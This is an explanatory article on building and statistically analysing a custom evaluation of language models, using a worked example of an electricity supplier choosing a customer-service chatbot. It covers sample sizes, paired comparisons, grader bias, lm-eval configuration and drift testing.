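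Results on individual tasks can also depart substantially from the common factor. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, two of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, both include a task in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. Despite the 95%, the rank correlation between these two tasks was only 0.29. Between the benchmarks' tasks on naming the group behind an attack, it was 0.24. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to different scoring rules, such as whether an answer can earn partial credit. A security company can't learn from the common factor which rule suits its work. Similarly, two models that were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index were 17 points apart on its work tasks.

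Unusual uses are the hardest to judge from a general ranking. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a benchmark's scores best when many models had been tested on it and its scores closely tracked those of another benchmark. A firm that translates Polish contracts may find no public test that resembles its work, so it has the least reason to trust a prediction. The researchers don't suggest that predictable benchmarks are unnecessary, since running one can reveal where a model fails.

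A short suite picked to predict most other scores may well drop the one test on which a specialist model does best. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to choose the tests, which protects specialists. With 100 metrics and a group size of 10, for instance, a model that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two in the short suite. The same guarantee holds for the top two places, the top three and so on. A model that comes first on only one metric has no such guarantee, so a translator whose needs appear in a single test out of 100 would still have to look up that test.

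## How can an evaluation be built for one use?

An organisation that can't find a public test close to its own work can build one. Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions from the supplier's documents, such as price lists, contract terms and safety advice. The supplier receives 20,000 questions a month and has narrowed the choice to three models.

### The decision and the questions

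*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose tests. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union.

The supplier has two decisions to make. The first is whether the most expensive model is worth £3,000 a month more than the cheapest. A wrong answer usually leads to a phone call that costs £5, so the expensive model would have to prevent 600 calls a month. With 20,000 questions a month, it would need to be 3 percentage points more accurate, so the test must be able to detect a gap of that size.

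The second decision is whether the chatbot may reply without a staff member reading the answer first. Replying without review calls for a higher standard. Researchers at Princeton University point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

The supplier then draws questions from its records and removes the customers' names. In a random draw of 1,600, only about 32 would concern dangerous situations, such as a power cut in a home with a breathing machine. If a model got half of those right, the standard error of its score on them would be about 9 percentage points. The supplier therefore draws extra questions of the rare kinds where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

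| Type of question | Share of real requests | Questions in the test | Answered correctly by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, meters and prices | 90% | 1,200 | 82% |
| Contracts and refunds | 8% | 250 | 64% |
| Danger and medical equipment | 2% | 150 | 50% |

The model got 1,219 of the 1,600 questions right, or 76.2%. That understates how well it would do with real customers, because the test contains too many hard questions. To correct for this, the supplier weights each type by its share of real requests:

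0.90 × 82% + 0.08 × 64% + 0.02 × 50% = 79.9%

The extra questions cut the standard error for dangerous situations to about 4 points. They make the overall average only slightly less precise, since these 1,600 questions estimate it about as well as 1,420 drawn at random.

One power cut may produce a hundred nearly identical questions, and the supplier learns little more from them than from one. The supplier should group these questions when computing the standard error. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

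### How many questions are enough?

Suppose first that the supplier tests two models on separate sets of n questions, and that both are about 80% accurate. A measured gap of 3 points reaches the 95% margin when

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.03

which gives n ≈ 1,370 questions for each model. Even then, if the true gap is 3 points, the supplier has only an even chance of detecting it, because the measured gap will fall below 3 points about half the time. For an 80% chance, 1.96 becomes 1.96 + 0.84, and n rises to about 2,790.

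Testing both models on the same questions takes far fewer. Some questions are hard for every model, and these no longer add noise to the comparison. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. If d is the share of such questions and g is the gap, the standard error of the gap is

√( (d − g²) / n )

Suppose that only the first model is right on 9.5% of the questions and only the second on 6.5%. Then d is 16% and g is 3%.

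| Aim | Separate questions, per model | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| A measured 3-point gap reaches the 95% margin | 1,370 | 680 |
| 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap | 2,790 | 1,390 |

Separate sets for two models would need 5,580 different questions in all, so sharing one set reduces the number to write by even more than the table shows. The supplier's 1,600 questions are enough for the second aim because they are equivalent to about 1,420 random ones.

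Testing two models on the same questions can realistically cut the number of questions needed by about half. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the number fell by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlapped. Kotawala also warns that three of the five standard sample-size calculators he checked give the number for one group, and users who adjust that number for the overlap end up with half the questions they need.

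Leaderboards can't easily report such comparisons because the method gives an error for each pair of models rather than for each model, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes. A buyer with three candidates can easily compare all three pairs, but if the models were all equally good, the chance that at least one pair would seem to differ significantly is about 12%, compared with 5% for a single pair. The simplest remedy is to test each pair at a third of the 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model that handles any number of candidates and allows for groups of related questions.

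These numbers are best read as minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Acceptable answers and the grader

Staff write down what a good answer to each question must include and what it must not say. An answer about leaving a contract early might have to state the £50 fee, mention that people moving house don't pay it, and avoid promising a refund. Some questions have no answer in the documents, and for those the chatbot should pass the customer to a person. At ten minutes per question, writing the criteria takes about 270 hours.

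The supplier uses another language model to apply the criteria and has to check this grader against people. A single agreement figure isn't enough, because the grader's mistakes can distort comparisons between models. Suppose the grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 0.95 × 80% + 0.20 × 20% = 80%, so the grader seems perfect. But a model that is right 84% of the time scores only 83%, which shrinks its lead from 4 points to 3. If a third model is also right 80% of the time but is more persuasive, and the grader passes 30% of its bad answers, it scores 82%.

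So two members of staff grade 200 answers from each candidate without knowing which model wrote them, and the supplier counts wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately for each model. The supplier can also use the staff's grades to correct the scores, a method called prediction-powered inference that the International Network suggests. If the grader passed 82% of all answers, and the staff's pass rate on the checked answers was 3 points lower than the grader's, the corrected score is 79%. If staff and grader disagree on 10% of the 200 answers, the correction has a standard error of about 2.2 points. It can therefore reveal a badly biased grader, but it can't settle which of two models is better when their scores are 3 points apart.

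### Everything the customer's answer depends on

The answer a customer gets depends on both the supplier's search tool, which picks passages from its documents, and the model, which writes an answer from them. If the tool finds the right passage for 90% of questions and the model answers 92% of those correctly, customers get a correct answer about 83% of the time, and a better model could add at most about 7 points. The supplier should therefore test the complete chatbot, and record the model's version, the prompt, the search tool, the date of the documents, the temperature and the provider.

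Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in a test unless the live system will use the same temperature, because lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can even make the average less certain.

The three models can have different prompts. The International Network recommends that evaluators always grade every model in the same way, but it allows them to adapt the prompts if they want to know what each model can do. A buyer wants to know this, but should put about the same effort into each model.

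Tuning has to use different questions from the final test. The Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With that split, a final set of 1,600 would require between 5,300 and 8,000 questions in all. But the Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so the supplier could reasonably tune on a few hundred questions.

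### Writing the test for lm-eval

The supplier can run this test in EleutherAI's harness with a short configuration file:

```yaml
task: supplier_questions
dataset_path: json
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    test: /private/final_questions.json
test_split: test
doc_to_text: "{{instructions}}\n\n{{passages}}\n\nCustomer's question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_target: "{{criteria}}"
output_type: generate_until
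generation_kwargs:
  do_sample: true
  temperature: 0.7
  max_gen_toks: 800
  until: ["Customer's question:"]
repeats: 5
scorer:
  type: supplier_grader
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The first lines load the questions from the supplier's own computer, an option that EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* describes. This keeps the questions off the public web, although testing a model through an API still sends them to the model's provider. The `doc_to_text` line builds the prompt by replacing the names in double brackets with values from the data file, and `doc_to_target` gives the grader the criteria. The stop sequence needs some thought, because the school mathematics example in *Your First Task*, EleutherAI's guide for beginners, stops the output at the first blank line, which would cut off a two-paragraph answer.

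This version puts the passages in the data file, so it tests the model without the search tool. The supplier can test the complete chatbot by putting it behind a local server that imitates OpenAI's interface, which lm-eval 0.4.12 supports, and sending it only the question.

The supplier has to write the `supplier_grader` program. EleutherAI's *Custom Scorers* includes a template for grading with a model but leaves the function that calls the grading model blank. The program must also average the five grades for each question, because the harness otherwise counts only the first.

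The beginners' guide recommends validating the file, printing a few finished prompts and trying a small number of questions before the full run. It also tells authors to raise the version number after any change that could affect the results.

The harness can then run the test, but the supplier still has to choose the questions, write the criteria and check the grader against people. By default, the harness would report the unweighted 76.2%, because it has no data on how common each type of question is. To weight the types, the supplier can write its own averaging function, as *Custom Metrics & Filters* explains, or apply the weights to the saved grades in a spreadsheet. The supplier also compares models outside the harness, and *evalci* is designed to do this question by question from lm-eval's output.

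### Repeats, failures and updates

The supplier asks each question five times, as the Princeton researchers did in their experiments. This shows whether a customer who asks again will get a different answer, and it makes the average more precise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

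Repeats can't replace new questions, though, because they reduce only the error caused by variation between runs of the model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the test's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The supplier needs the second, because next month's customers will ask new questions. But a new question takes ten minutes of staff time, while another answer to an old one costs a few pence, so some repeats are worth running.

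Staff should then read the failures, starting with the questions that only one of two models got right, since these produce the gap between their scores. With the figures above, there would be about 256 such questions. A wrong answer may come from the model, but the search tool may also have missed the passage, the document may be out of date, or the criteria may be wrong. Changing the model would fix only the first of these problems. When the Princeton researchers read the records of a customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the accuracy scores did not show. They also found that errors in the benchmark's answer key made some agents look overconfident when they were right.

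The supplier should count harmful answers to the dangerous questions separately. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 150 of them, its true rate could be as high as 2%, so the supplier might send all such questions to staff.

The supplier has to run the test again when the provider updates the model. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test rarely finds one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a better procedure, which is to decide in advance how large a change would matter and then check whether the data rule out a change that large. It also compares two samples from an unchanged model to make sure that the method doesn't report a difference where there is none.

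Suppose the supplier will accept a drop of up to 2 points. The new version scores 0.4 points lower than the old one, and on 8% of questions only one of the two versions is right. With the full test, the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.9 to +1.1 points, so the new version passes. With 200 random questions, the interval would run from −4.3 to +3.5. The drop would still not be significant, but the supplier couldn't rule out a 4-point drop.

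### Official guidance and the evidence

Official guidance has more on running existing tests than on building new ones. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists organisations that deploy AI among the draft's intended readers. It says such benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network's document builds on this draft and explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results.

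In August, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which covers custom tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the framework's four-stage method, an organisation starts from its own objectives and assembles tests to measure them. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), by the standards body ANSI, presents the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Both NIST documents are voluntary.

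The evidence that a local test leads to a better choice than a public ranking is mostly indirect. Epoch AI's trial on its own work comes close to direct evidence, since it separated two models that its public index did not. But the trial had few tasks and didn't measure what happened after someone chose a model. A direct study would have some organisations choose by ranking and others by their own test, then compare an outcome such as how many customers had to call back. Until someone runs such a study, the case for local tests rests on the sampling argument, which is strong for typical requests as long as those requests stay the same.

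### Where a local test falls short

Both the requests and the correct answers change over time. People may ask a chatbot things they would never have put in an email, and they may ask follow-up questions, which this test doesn't include. A new price list immediately makes some of the criteria wrong. The supplier can draw a hundred new questions each month and treat a clear drop in the score as a reason to rebuild the test.

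The chatbot can also overfit to its test. If staff see that it failed a question about the £50 fee and add the fee to the prompt, it will get that question right next time without getting better at the many similar ones. Over a year of such fixes, the score will rise faster than the quality of the service. Staff can slow this down by moving each question they have used for a fix into the tuning set and replacing it in the test with a new one.

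Nobody outside the company can check the result or compare it with their own, because the questions are private. The model's developer can't use the result to find out what to improve, and another electricity supplier can't reuse the evaluation without the same documents. As a partial remedy, the company can run one public benchmark through the same set-up. The International Network recommends comparing early results with published scores in any case, because a large discrepancy may mean the provider is running a degraded version of the model.

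Test size limits small organisations the most. With 200 questions and the same overlap between models as before, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 8 points or more. That is enough to rule out a bad model, but not to tell which of two good models is better.

The supplier can use public benchmarks for a first cut, from thirty models to three, provided that it picks tests resembling its task, such as answering questions from supplied documents, and discards only models that are far behind. It shouldn't use them to choose between models with similar scores. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that for four of the nine neighbouring pairs, even 12,032 questions were too few to reliably detect a gap of the size shown. When he allowed for questions on the same subject being related, the number rose to six pairs.

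Some organisations need only the first cut. If a shop had 500 questions a month and the same £5 cost per mistake, 3 extra points of accuracy would save it £75 a month. At that rate, it would take years to repay 270 hours of staff time. The shop would do better to take a cheap model that scores well in public tests, try it on 50 real questions and read every answer.
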